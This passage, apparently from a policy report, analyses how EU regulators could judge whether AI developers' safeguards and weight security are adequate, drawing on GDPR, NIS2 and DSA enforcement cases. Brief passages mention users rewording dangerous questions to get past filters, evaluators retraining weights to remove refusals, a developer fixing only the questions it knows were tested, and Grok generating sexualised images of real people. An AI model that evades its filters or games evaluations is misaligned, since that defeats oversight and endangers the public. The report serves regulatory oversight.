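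The glossary describes the non-state attack a developer must plan for as roughly comparable to an operation by ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to 1 million euros on it. They already have substantial attack infrastructure but no access to the company. That sounds more like a well-organised criminal group than a major intelligence service. A developer that expects state attackers must add them to its security goal, but the Code gives no comparable description of their resources.

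Measure 6.2 then requires appropriate mitigations to meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix has five groups of measures, and pairs each objective with a way of achieving it:

| Area | Examples from Appendix 4 |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, regular software updates |
| Stored and running weights | A register of every copy, encryption with at least 256-bit security, restricted access to data centres |
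| Software with access to the weights | Permissions checked at least every six months, limits on the rate of output |
| Insiders | Background checks, isolated environments for running models |
| Assurance | Simulated attacks, rewards for people who report flaws, a team that responds to alerts |

A developer can replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective. For example, the appendix lists policies on removable media as a way to reduce malware. A company that has physically disabled the USB ports on its machines could argue that it has met the objective another way. It would have to justify the substitution in its Model Report.

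The developer may also introduce the security measures in stages as a model's capabilities grow. A half-trained model that still writes poorly does not need as much protection as the finished model. The security duty continues until the developer securely deletes the weights or makes them publicly available for download.

A regulator can therefore judge security more easily than safety. An official can compare a company's practices with the appendix line by line, or hire a team of ten to spend several months trying to steal the weights. If the team succeeded within the budget, the developer would struggle to argue that it had met its security goal. Measure 5.1 describes no such attacker, so whether safety mitigations are "sufficiently robust" depends much more on which scenarios the developer chose to consider.

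### Two ways to do less, and a hard case for each

Appendix 2 requires a developer seeking the "similarly safe or safer" waiver of outside tests to compare its model with the reference model separately for each systemic risk. A model could therefore qualify for the waiver on biological weapons and still need outside testing for cyberattacks. The waiver is also unavailable if the developer foresees a materially different way for the harm to occur. The developer may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase risk.

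Small gains can accumulate. Suppose outside evaluators test a model that scores 42% on a test of practical biology. The developer then releases five successors, each 2 points better than the last, and uses each one as the reference for the next:

42 + (5 × 2) = 52.

That was the score in the earlier invented example, where the size of the safety margin decided whether the developer needed stronger safeguards. The developer would have reached that score without any outsider testing the five newer models for this risk. Appendix 2 does not expressly forbid such a chain. An official could object that the five gains together are material, and that the comparison must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin". The objection seems right insofar as the exemption is for models that add no material risk, but to raise it, the official would have to notice the pattern across several reports.

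If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone found a reliable way around its safeguards, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The six months shouldn't delay a response to the danger, because Measure 4.2 still applies.

The other exemption releases a model from all of Commitment 6, which covers security, if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing the weaker model. Unlike Appendix 2, this exemption has no conditions about benchmarks, safety margins or how well the developer knows the other model.

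Suppose a company's private model scores 50% on a coding test and 60% on a biology test. A downloadable model scores 80% on coding but only 35% on biology, because its developer removed virology papers from the training data. The downloadable model has the higher average, 57.5% against 55%, but a terrorist interested in viruses would still want to steal the private one. The exemption refers only to "the model's capabilities". The company could argue that this means overall ability, since the drafters specified a risk-by-risk comparison in Appendix 2 but not here. An official could answer that the private model is not inferior if it is better at biology, the capability that makes its theft dangerous.

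### Interpreting the Code by its purpose

Recital (i) supports the official's position because it calls for every commitment to be interpreted in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Commitment 6 exists to keep the risks from theft and unauthorised access acceptable, and exempting the private model would defeat that purpose. Even if the company won the argument about the Code, Article 55 would still require it to protect the model adequately.

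*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study that the European Commission's digital department published in October 2026, applies this kind of reasoning to another part of the Code, Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk and what resources those people need. The study starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of the provision. It also applies general principles of EU law, especially proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that an interpretation should give a rule practical effect. It uses this analysis and practice in other safety-critical industries to develop priorities for providers and a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities.

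The study's method suits the dispute about the private model, although the study is not about safeguards. The ordinary meaning of "capabilities" does not settle the question, and the contrast with Appendix 2 gives the company some support. Purpose and practical effect both favour protecting the weights. Proportionality would help the company if security added cost and no protection, but here security would protect an ability that the public cannot already download.

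The AI Office can also settle such questions through guidance, because recital (i) requires signatories to interpret the chapter in line with that guidance. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's web edition, the chairs recommended that the AI Office provide ongoing guidance. A related argument is that a developer may relax its safeguards because other models pose a comparable risk. According to the German trade-press article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office accepts clauses based on this argument only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

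## How courts and regulators judge appropriate security under the GDPR and NIS2

EU law required "appropriate" safeguards for personal data and computer networks before the Code required them for AI models, so courts and regulators have already decided whether particular organisations' safeguards were good enough. The two main laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and protects information about identifiable people, and NIS2, a 2022 directive on the security of the networks behind important services.

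### The GDPR's security duty

Article 32 of the GDPR requires technical and organisational measures that "ensure a level of security appropriate to the risk". It applies to controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, and to processors, which handle data on someone else's behalf. They must take account of the state of the art, the cost of the measures, the nature and purpose of what they do with the data, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The UK kept the same wording in *Article 32 Security of processing* after leaving the EU.

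A running club with a list of its members' email addresses may need little more than a strong password and a reputable email service. A company that pays pensions to millions of people needs much stronger protection, because a thief could do far more damage with its records. Article 32 of the GDPR mentions encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident and regular testing of the measures, but only "as appropriate", and it doesn't give either organisation a complete list of what it must do.

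Unlike the Code's definition of "appropriate", Article 32 expressly makes cost relevant. The pension company can therefore argue that a measure was too expensive for the protection it offered.

Under the GDPR's accountability principle in Article 5(2), a controller must also be able to show that it complies, and Article 24 repeats this for the measures it takes. Following an approved code of conduct can help show compliance, much as signing the AI Code helps a developer, but it is not conclusive.

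### The Bulgarian tax agency case

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted these duties in December 2023. A case note, *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), describes the ruling as the first specifically about the GDPR's security requirements.

The CJEU's *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) arose from a cyberattack on Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. In July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the agency's computer system and published personal data online. The attack affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. VB claimed 1,000 leva (about 510 euros) in damages because she feared that someone might misuse her data, or even blackmail, assault or kidnap her.

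The agency produced documents to show that it had taken all necessary precautions, and argued that it could not be liable for an attack by outsiders. The first court dismissed VB's claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR.

The CJEU held that a breach does not by itself prove that security measures were inappropriate. A duty to provide security "appropriate to the risk" accepts that some risk will remain. The Court added that it would make no sense to have controllers demonstrate that their measures were appropriate if they also had to prevent every breach. A controller whose data is stolen by an exceptionally skilled thief must be allowed to show that its security was appropriate.

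The CJEU then described two steps for a court reviewing the measures. The court first identifies the risks of a breach and their possible consequences, considering how likely and how severe they are. It then decides whether the measures were appropriate to those risks, given the state of the art, the cost and the other criteria in Article 32. The controller has some discretion in choosing its measures, but the court "must carry out an examination of the substance of those measures" and cannot consider only how the controller intended to meet its obligations.

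Suppose the tax agency had a written policy of checking for suspicious log-ins once a month, and its staff never missed a check. Under the CJEU's ruling, a court must consider whether monthly checks would be effective against a thief who can copy a database in an afternoon, as well as whether the agency followed its policy.

The CJEU also held that a controller sued for compensation must prove its measures were appropriate. It derived this from the accountability principle, which it called a rule of general application. It added that the right to compensation would lose much of its effectiveness if victims had to prove the measures inadequate. The first Bulgarian court had therefore been wrong to place the burden of proof on the claimant.

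The Court held that a controller does not always need an expert's report to discharge that burden, and that a report is not enough by itself. A recent review by an independent public authority might make a report unnecessary, and a judge who has a report must still assess the measures objectively.

The agency also could not escape liability merely because outsiders carried out the attack. It had to prove that it was in no way responsible for the damage, for example by showing that no security failure of its own had caused the harm. Fear of misuse could count as damage, but the national court had to check that the fear was well founded. The CJEU left the outcome of VB's claim to the Bulgarian court.

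### How the British regulator judged Capita

In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined the outsourcing company Capita and its pensions subsidiary a total of £14 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) describes an attack that began on 22 March 2023, when an employee downloaded a malicious file. About four and a half hours later, the attackers had an administrator account with wide powers over the network. By the end of the month they had copied data on 6,656,037 people and tried to install ransomware on at least 1,057 machines.

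The attackers got so far partly because Capita had not divided its administrator accounts into tiers. In a tiered network, an account that controls the central servers cannot be used on an ordinary laptop, so an intruder cannot find traces of its password there. Capita also lacked a system for granting administrator powers only when staff needed them and only for a short time.

The ICO relied on advice from Microsoft and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, along with published lists of security controls, to establish that such measures were normal practice. Because the Centre had recommended tiered accounts in February 2018, the ICO dated this failure from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect and almost five years before the attack.

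Testers who attacked parts of Capita's network on its behalf had also warned it of the weakness at least three times between August 2022 and February 2023. Capita ran 139 such tests in the year to March 2023, but apparently none on the systems that lost data. It told the ICO that it could not analyse the results across the company because its business units managed their own tests, but its written standard required those units to send every report to a central security office.

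The ICO's other finding was about Capita's slow response to alerts. Capita's security software raised an alert within ten minutes of the download and rated it "high". Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, but it took 58 hours to cut the infected laptop off from the network. It often had only one analyst per shift, and since November 2022 it had met the one-hour target for less than 30% of high-priority alerts.

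No standard sets an exact response time for companies, so the ICO compared Capita's one-hour target with the published targets of 16 other security services. Those targets ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over an hour, so the ICO considered Capita's target reasonable and its 58-hour response far too long. It found that even a four-hour response would probably have contained the attack.

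Capita objected that it had deliberately set this internal target high to drive improvement, and that the ICO had exceeded its remit by commenting on it. The ICO replied that it had to consider a company's internal measures as well as common practice in the industry. The comparison with industry practice matters because, if regulators judged companies only against their own targets, a cautious company with an ambitious target could be worse off than a careless one that gave itself a week to respond.

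The ICO considered cost separately for each failure. It accepted that introducing tiered accounts across such a large network would be complex and potentially expensive, but weighed this against the security benefits, the risks to the people whose data Capita held, and the company's size and resources. Capita more than doubled its number of analysts after the attack, and the ICO took this as evidence that the company could reasonably have paid for more analysts earlier.

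The ICO first proposed fines totalling £45 million. It reduced them to £8 million for Capita plc and £6 million for the subsidiary after considering the companies' objections and reaching an agreement in which they admitted the infringements and promised not to appeal. No court has therefore tested the ICO's reasoning, and a British decision does not bind EU regulators. But the decision shows that a regulator can examine the substance of a company's security and explain in detail why it was too weak.

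Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists recent ICO actions against Advanced Computer Software Group, DPP Law and the genetic-testing company 23andMe for failings similar to Capita's. The European Data Protection Board's *One-stop-shop case digest* (2024) analyses how national authorities in the EU have applied Article 32.

Other companies can also learn from such decisions what regulators expect. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) includes advice drawn from the regulator's findings, such as sharing test results across the whole organisation and responding promptly to early warnings. A company that ignores this advice will find it harder to claim it did not know what security was appropriate.

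### NIS2 and its detailed rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, applies a similar standard to organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Because it is a directive, member states must impose its duties through national law. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists it as in force, with a current consolidated text dated 27 December 2022.

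Article 21 of NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to network security and to prevent or limit the effects of incidents. The assessment takes into account the state of the art, relevant technical standards and cost, mostly as under the GDPR. Proportionality also depends on an organisation's size, its exposure to risk, and the likelihood and severity of incidents, including their social and economic effects. A national grid operator can need stronger measures than a small firm using the same software, because a failure at the grid could cut off power to millions of people.

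Unlike the GDPR, NIS2 has a list of minimum measures. Eduverse's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*, a reprint of the articles, describes it as a ten-point list. It covers:

- policies on risk analysis and the security of information systems;
- handling incidents;
- backups, disaster recovery and crisis management;
- the security of suppliers;
- security when buying, developing and maintaining systems;
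- assessing whether the measures work;
- basic security practices and training;
- cryptography and encryption;
- staff security, access control and keeping track of equipment and data;
- multi-factor authentication and secure communications, where appropriate.

An organisation with no backups would have an obvious gap, but the list does not specify how good its backups must be. The Commission has set much more detailed rules for some digital businesses, including providers of cloud computing, data centres, search engines and social networks. These rules entered into force on 7 November 2024, according to *Implementing Regulation Developing NIS2 Rules for Certain Digital Service Providers*, a note by the law firm Hunton.

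*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* bases its requirements on existing technical standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, one of the benchmarks the ICO used to assess Capita. EUR-Lex lists the regulation as in force. Its recitals suggest, for example, that a company's inventory of equipment and data could record who is responsible for each item and when it last received a security update.

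A company that is too small to meet a requirement can use another measure that achieves the same purpose. For example, a very small firm that struggles to give conflicting responsibilities to different people might have managers supervise the work more closely or keep more detailed logs. Some requirements apply only where appropriate, applicable or feasible, and a company that decides not to apply one of these should document its reasons clearly.

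These companies therefore have to explain some of their choices, as developers do under the AI Code. But in their case, the Commission wrote the requirement they are departing from. An official can compare a company's explanation with that requirement and with *Technical Implementation Guidance* (2025), which adds practical advice from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The AI Act could develop in the same way if the Commission adopted common specifications for general-purpose models under Article 41.

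### What carries over to AI

The CJEU's two-step review would suit a dispute about AI safeguards. An official could first assess how much a model might help someone make a dangerous virus, then decide whether the developer's filter is good enough for that risk. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, and reviewing only their paperwork would not show whether they had done so.

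The CJEU's reasoning on the burden of proof is harder to apply to Article 55 of the AI Act, because it relied on the GDPR's accountability principle and victims' right to claim compensation, and Article 55 contains neither. A developer could argue that the AI Office must prove its safeguards inadequate. The AI Office could answer that signatories promise to justify their risk decisions in Model Reports, and that other providers must demonstrate compliance by other means. That answer seems persuasive on who must produce evidence, but it is less clear who should lose if the evidence leaves real doubt.

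Security regulators' experience is most useful for protecting model weights. The attackers at Capita took over an administrator account, and a thief might steal weights the same way. If an AI developer let such accounts log in to ordinary laptops, the regulator would criticize it much as it did Capita and could use much of the same guidance.

A regulator has much less evidence for judging safeguards against misuse. When the ICO assessed Capita's 58-hour delay, it could cite an estimate that intruders take an average of 1 hour and 58 minutes to move from the first computer to another. Security companies can estimate this because they have seen many intrusions. An AI developer deciding how quickly to review a suspicious series of questions about viruses has no comparable record of biological attacks to consult. An official may also struggle to find 16 comparable services, because there are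 so few providers of systemic-risk models.

The lack of past cases makes it especially hard to weigh likelihood against cost. Suppose two experts agree that a certain attack would kill 100,000 people. One puts the chance of it happening in a given year at one in 10,000, and the other at one in 10 million. The expected number of deaths is then:

100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 a year, or

100,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.01 a year.

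A costly safeguard that halved the risk would prevent an expected five deaths a year on the first estimate, but only one every 200 years on the second. Data-protection regulators also deal with uncertain risks, but they can use the many past breaches to help rule out the least plausible estimates.

Settled practice also makes a penalty easier to defend as fair. The ICO could point to advice on tiered accounts that was five years old at the time of the attack. An AI developer whose filter failed could more plausibly argue that nobody had told it what a good filter looked like. That argument would be weaker if the developer had released the model after its own testers repeatedly beat the filter, because those results, like Capita's tests, would show that it knew about the weakness.

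However, an official would have to find those results in time. The ICO concluded that Capita's network had been inadequately protected since 2018, but it did so only after the attack, with the help of Microsoft's forensic reports on the intrusion. If a model could help cause mass casualties, a regulator would need to examine its safeguards before anyone got past them.

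## How the Digital Services Act tests mitigation of systemic risk

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU regulation on online platforms, companies report their risks and safeguards to officials every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Much as under the AI Code, each company assesses its own systemic risks and chooses its own mitigations, and the European Commission supervises the result. Only one of the Commission's first three DSA fines, issued between December 2025 and July 2026, was for inadequate mitigation. That fine, against the online marketplace AliExpress, was also for a poor risk assessment.

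### What platforms must do

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services that about 10% of the EU's population, or 45 million people, use each month. The Commission designates these services (Peers, 2026). Only the Commission can enforce the systemic-risk duties against them, according to *The Commission takes the lead*, a briefing by the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

Article 34 requires a designated platform to identify, analyse and assess the risks that arise from how its service works and how people use it. The platform must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article lists four groups of risk, which cover illegal content; fundamental rights; elections and public security; and health and the protection of children. *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) describes this duty as shifting scrutiny from content to the systems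 that distribute it. TikTok, for example, has to consider how its algorithm chooses the next video as well as what the video contains.

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation. Suppose a marketplace finds that traders are selling fake designer handbags. A warning that nobody reads would be ineffective, while closing the whole marketplace would be effective but disproportionate. Requiring traders to prove that the brand has authorised them might satisfy Article 35 if the marketplace has enough staff to check the proof. The article sets no limit on how many fake handbags may remain on sale.

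Under Article 37, the platform must pay for a yearly independent audit, which ends in an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justifying doing something else. An auditor can easily confirm that a marketplace employs moderators, but Article 35 provides no benchmark for judging whether it employs enough.

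The Commission can demand information, open formal proceedings and issue preliminary findings, to which the company may reply. It can close a case by making the company's own commitments binding, or it can impose a fine of up to 6% of global annual turnover, twice the AI Act's 3% cap for general-purpose models.

### AliExpress, from risk report to fine

The European Commission designated AliExpress under the Digital Services Act in April 2023 and first asked it for information that November, according to the Commission's register of enforcement actions. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 14 March 2024. Its concerns included the tracing of traders and researchers' access to data, according to PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026).

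On 18 June 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from AliExpress on most of its concerns, including the transparency of advertising and recommendations. The same day, it issued preliminary findings that AliExpress had breached its duties to assess and mitigate the risk of illegal products (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission confirmed those findings on 20 July 2026 and fined the company €550 million. *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) gives both grounds for the fine, including a failure "to take effective measures" to reduce the spread of illegal products.

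AliExpress's risk assessment was poor. The company had not properly examined whether it had enough moderators for the number of listings, and it overestimated how well its detection system worked. It had also paid too little attention to its recommendations and advertisements, which were promoting illegal products. Finally, it relied on a single indicator that did not properly measure whether moderation stopped illegal products from appearing, or from reappearing in a similar form.

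An invented example shows why that last point matters. Users report 1,000 illegal listings and a marketplace removes 950 of them, so it reports a removal rate of 95%. The traders then put 900 of the products back on sale with new photographs:

1,000 − 950 + 900 = 950 illegal listings.

The marketplace has reduced illegal listings by only 5%. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it counted the dangerous questions its filter blocked without checking how many users reworded them and got an answer.

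On mitigation, the Commission found that counterfeits, unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics stayed on sale for weeks after AliExpress had detected them, and that shops AliExpress had penalised for selling illegal goods remained open. It also found that traders put products in the wrong category to qualify for looser checks, and that AliExpress had too few staff to catch them. According to the Commission, traders also got around AliExpress's requirement for proof of brand authorisation, and AliExpress removed their products only later.

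The Commission used AliExpress's risk reports for 2023 and 2024, the company's answers to two requests for information, material from third parties and tests by the Commission's own staff. PPC Land's account of the evidence does not mention AliExpress's audits, though the third-party material may have included them. The tests showed that AliExpress had recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them, and that a large volume remained in circulation.

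AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said the Commission had ignored its "sound risk management framework" and recent improvements (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). The company told DW (2026) that it planned to appeal. An appeal would let the EU courts rule on how much Article 35 requires.

AliExpress had until 20 October 2026 to submit a plan for fixing the breaches. The European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, then has a month to give its opinion, and the Commission has another month to decide on the plan and set a period for carrying it out. If AliExpress does not comply, the Commission can impose recurring penalties.

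The Commission took 28 months from opening proceedings to issuing the fine. An AI developer could replace its leading model several times in that period, so a decision that took as long might concern safeguards on a model the developer had already withdrawn.

### How far the Commission judged the safeguards

A regulator that could only check whether a company kept its promises would still have had a case against AliExpress for some of its failures. The company had a policy of penalising traders but did not enforce it properly.

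The findings on brand authorisation and staffing required more judgement. AliExpress had an authorisation system, but the Commission found that it did not work well enough. Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*, a legal briefing, observes that the Commission treated the ratio of moderators to workload as a matter of compliance rather than leaving it to business judgement, as a company might have expected. The decision is therefore a precedent for a regulator finding that a company's chosen safeguards were too weak.

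The Commission did not need to set an acceptable number of illegal products to reach any of its announced findings, because the safeguards were weak enough to condemn without one. It could also rely on other laws that already determine whether a toy is unsafe or a handbag counterfeit. AI Office staff could test a model's filter in much the same way, by asking it dangerous questions, but fewer laws specify which answers a model must never give. The staff would also find it harder to show that a bad answer had made an attack more likely.

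### Temu and the problem of formulaic reports

Companies write their own risk assessments under the Digital Services Act and may be tempted to fill them with general statements that would suit any competitor. The European Commission has treated such an assessment as a breach in itself. In May 2026 it fined the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million over its 2024 risk assessment. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping rather than specific evidence about its own service.

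Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that "risk assessments are not box-ticking exercises" and that Temu's assessment underestimated concrete risks and lacked solid evidence (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine*).

To show that Temu had underestimated the risk, the Commission had to measure it, so an independent organisation bought products from the site on its behalf. A very high percentage of the phone chargers it tested failed basic electrical safety standards, and a high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to severe safety risks, some because small parts could come off and choke a child. Customs and product-safety authorities had also recorded high rates of non-compliance in the categories tested. An AI regulator could use this approach against a developer that rated its model's biological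 risk as low, but the regulator would need test results, either its own or someone else's.

The Commission had evidence of dangerous goods on sale on Temu, but it did not base the fine on a finding that Temu's mitigations were inadequate. Temu called the fine disproportionate and objected that the decision concerned its first DSA assessment and did not reflect its current systems.

In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's five-measure action plan. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes mostly promises of better analysis. Temu will assess risks specific to its platform, use "reliable metrics" to see whether its safeguards work, and examine the limits of its moderation and the effect of its recommendations. This analysis will benefit shoppers only if Temu acts on what it finds.

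### The cases by ground

The Commission issued its first DSA fine in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million over misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and restrictions on researchers' access to public data. The fine did not involve Article 35. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application for a badge. X argued that it needed more guidelines before the Commission could enforce the law, but the Commission answered that the DSA was enforceable as it stood, according to Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*. An AI developer that complained that "appropriate" is vague could expect a similar answer, although the rules X broke were more specific than Article 35 or the Code.

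The Commission did not publish the X decision, but a committee of the US House of Representatives did. When Alaphilippe's organisation asked the Commission why, one reason it gave was that publication might make companies less willing to cooperate. This secrecy makes it harder for other platforms to learn how much mitigation is enough. They can study the ICO's detailed notice on Capita, but for DSA cases they often have only a press release.

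In 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not first assessed the risks, including addiction. After TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards feature from the EU permanently (Cullen International, 2024), the Commission closed the case that August without a fine. The withdrawal ended users' exposure to the feature, but the Commission never had to decide what safeguards would have made it acceptable.

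| Case | Ground | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | Missing assessment before launch | Closed in August 2024 with a binding commitment |
| X: badges, advertisements and data | Deceptive design and lack of transparency | Fined €120 million in December 2025 |
| Temu | Poor assessment | Fined €200 million in May 2026; action plan accepted in October |
| AliExpress | Poor assessment and inadequate mitigation | Fined €550 million in July 2026; company plans to appeal |
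| Meta: reporting of illegal content | Obstacles to reporting and appeals | Commitments in November 2026; four months to implement them |
| Meta: addictive design | Inadequate mitigation | Preliminary findings in July 2026 |
| TikTok: addictive design and "For You" feed | Poor assessment and inadequate mitigation, in both sets of findings | Preliminary findings in February and November 2026 |
| Meta: scam advertisements | Poor assessment and inadequate mitigation | Preliminary findings in December 2026 |
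| X: Grok | Possible missing assessment and inadequate mitigation | Under investigation since January 2026 |

### TikTok and Meta

The TikTok case could go further than the AliExpress case in testing what counts as effective mitigation. On 6 November 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings on the "For You" feed, which recommends more of whatever a user watches. The Commission is concerned that someone who watches videos about sadness or body image can end up with an endless stream of them. The findings cover both risk assessment and mitigation, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

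TikTok had already introduced safeguards, including a "not interested" button, but the Commission considered them ineffective. The Commission suggested alternatives, such as no longer using viewing time to choose videos, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). A senior official admitted that the Commission was targeting TikTok's business model, which depends on keeping users engaged.

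That makes proportionality much more important than it was for AliExpress, which could hardly defend leaving dangerous toys on sale for weeks. TikTok can argue that the changes would spoil a product that millions enjoy, and that harm to mental health is harder to measure than the chemicals in a toy. The company rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. If the Commission confirms them, it will have rejected safeguards that a company had put into operation, in a case where reasonable people could disagree about the size of the risk. AI developers will probably have similar disputes with the AI Office.

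The Commission has made similar demands of Meta. In July 2026, it called for changes to Facebook and Instagram, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). On 3 December, it issued preliminary findings that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements or done enough about the fake accounts behind them. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reports that the Commission wants measures including advertiser verification.

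Meta settled a more straightforward dispute in November by promising to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. The Commission can check that commitment by counting clicks, without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### X and the risk it left out

The investigation of X over Grok concerns an AI system directly. Grok is xAI's chatbot, which is available within X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could have it alter photographs of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in sexualised positions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Commission's investigation was still open when she wrote on 3 December 2026.

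X had produced three annual risk reports by then without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, X acknowledged that child sexual abuse material was a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls sufficient. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it.

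She argues that X also failed to adopt mitigations that matched the danger, because it had underestimated the risk. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while an estimated 83.5 million people used the chatbot each month in the last quarter of that year. If the Commission applied its reasoning about AliExpress's moderators to X, the company would find it very hard to defend that level of staffing.

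The AI Code requires developers to assess four risks, which offers some protection against this kind of omission, but sexual abuse imagery is not one of the four. If a developer left it out without good reason, the AI Office would have to notice and challenge this.

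## What the EU AI Office can examine, order and fine

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, mostly through its AI Office. By then the Office had spent a year discussing safeguards with developers in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these dialogues as a "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where they are not enough.

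| Article | Power | When the Office can use it | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Act on an alert from the scientific panel | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or an unrecognised systemic-risk model | Nothing yet |
| 91 | Request information | It needs the information to check compliance | Documents and answers |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | The information is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | Access to the model |
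| 93 | Request measures | They are necessary and appropriate; mitigation also requires an evaluation that raised serious concern | The measures, which can include withdrawing the model |
| 101 | Fine | The developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules or refused one of the requests above | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

### Alerts and information requests

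The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise the Office. *Article 90* (European Commission) lets the panel send a "qualified alert" when it has "reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, which is a low bar. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. While preparing it, the panel can ask the Commission to obtain documents from a developer, according to a recital reproduced by SpringLex (2024). The Commission may use its other powers after an alert but is not required to, and it can also act without one. For example, Article 89 allows companies that build products on a model to complain about its developer.

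Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any further information needed to check compliance. According to Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and the deadline. A signatory has already supplied its Model Report, so the Commission would usually ask for the underlying evidence, such as every answer from a biology test where the report gave only samples.

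A developer can be fined for giving the Office a false or incomplete answer. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single ceiling of 3% of turnover or 15 million euros for every kind of violation, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover for false or incomplete answers. Under Article 101, the maximum fine for misleading the Office about a filter is therefore the same as for having a bad filter.

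### Testing the model

The Office can use documents to check whether a developer's explanation is complete and consistent, but it needs the model itself to find out whether the safeguards work. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate a model either to check compliance, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. "In particular" suggests that the Office can investigate a systemic risk without an alert. Either way, it must first consult the AI Board.

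The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and to everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

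Evaluators who have a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous questions and then measure what it can do. Access to the hosting infrastructure lets them examine filters that run outside the model. If their queries aren't logged, the developer can't find out which questions they asked and fix only the responses to those.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

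### What the Office must prove to demand better safeguards

Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission its clearest power to judge that mitigations are inadequate. The Commission may ask a developer to implement mitigations where an Article 92 evaluation "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" at EU level. The request must be necessary and appropriate.

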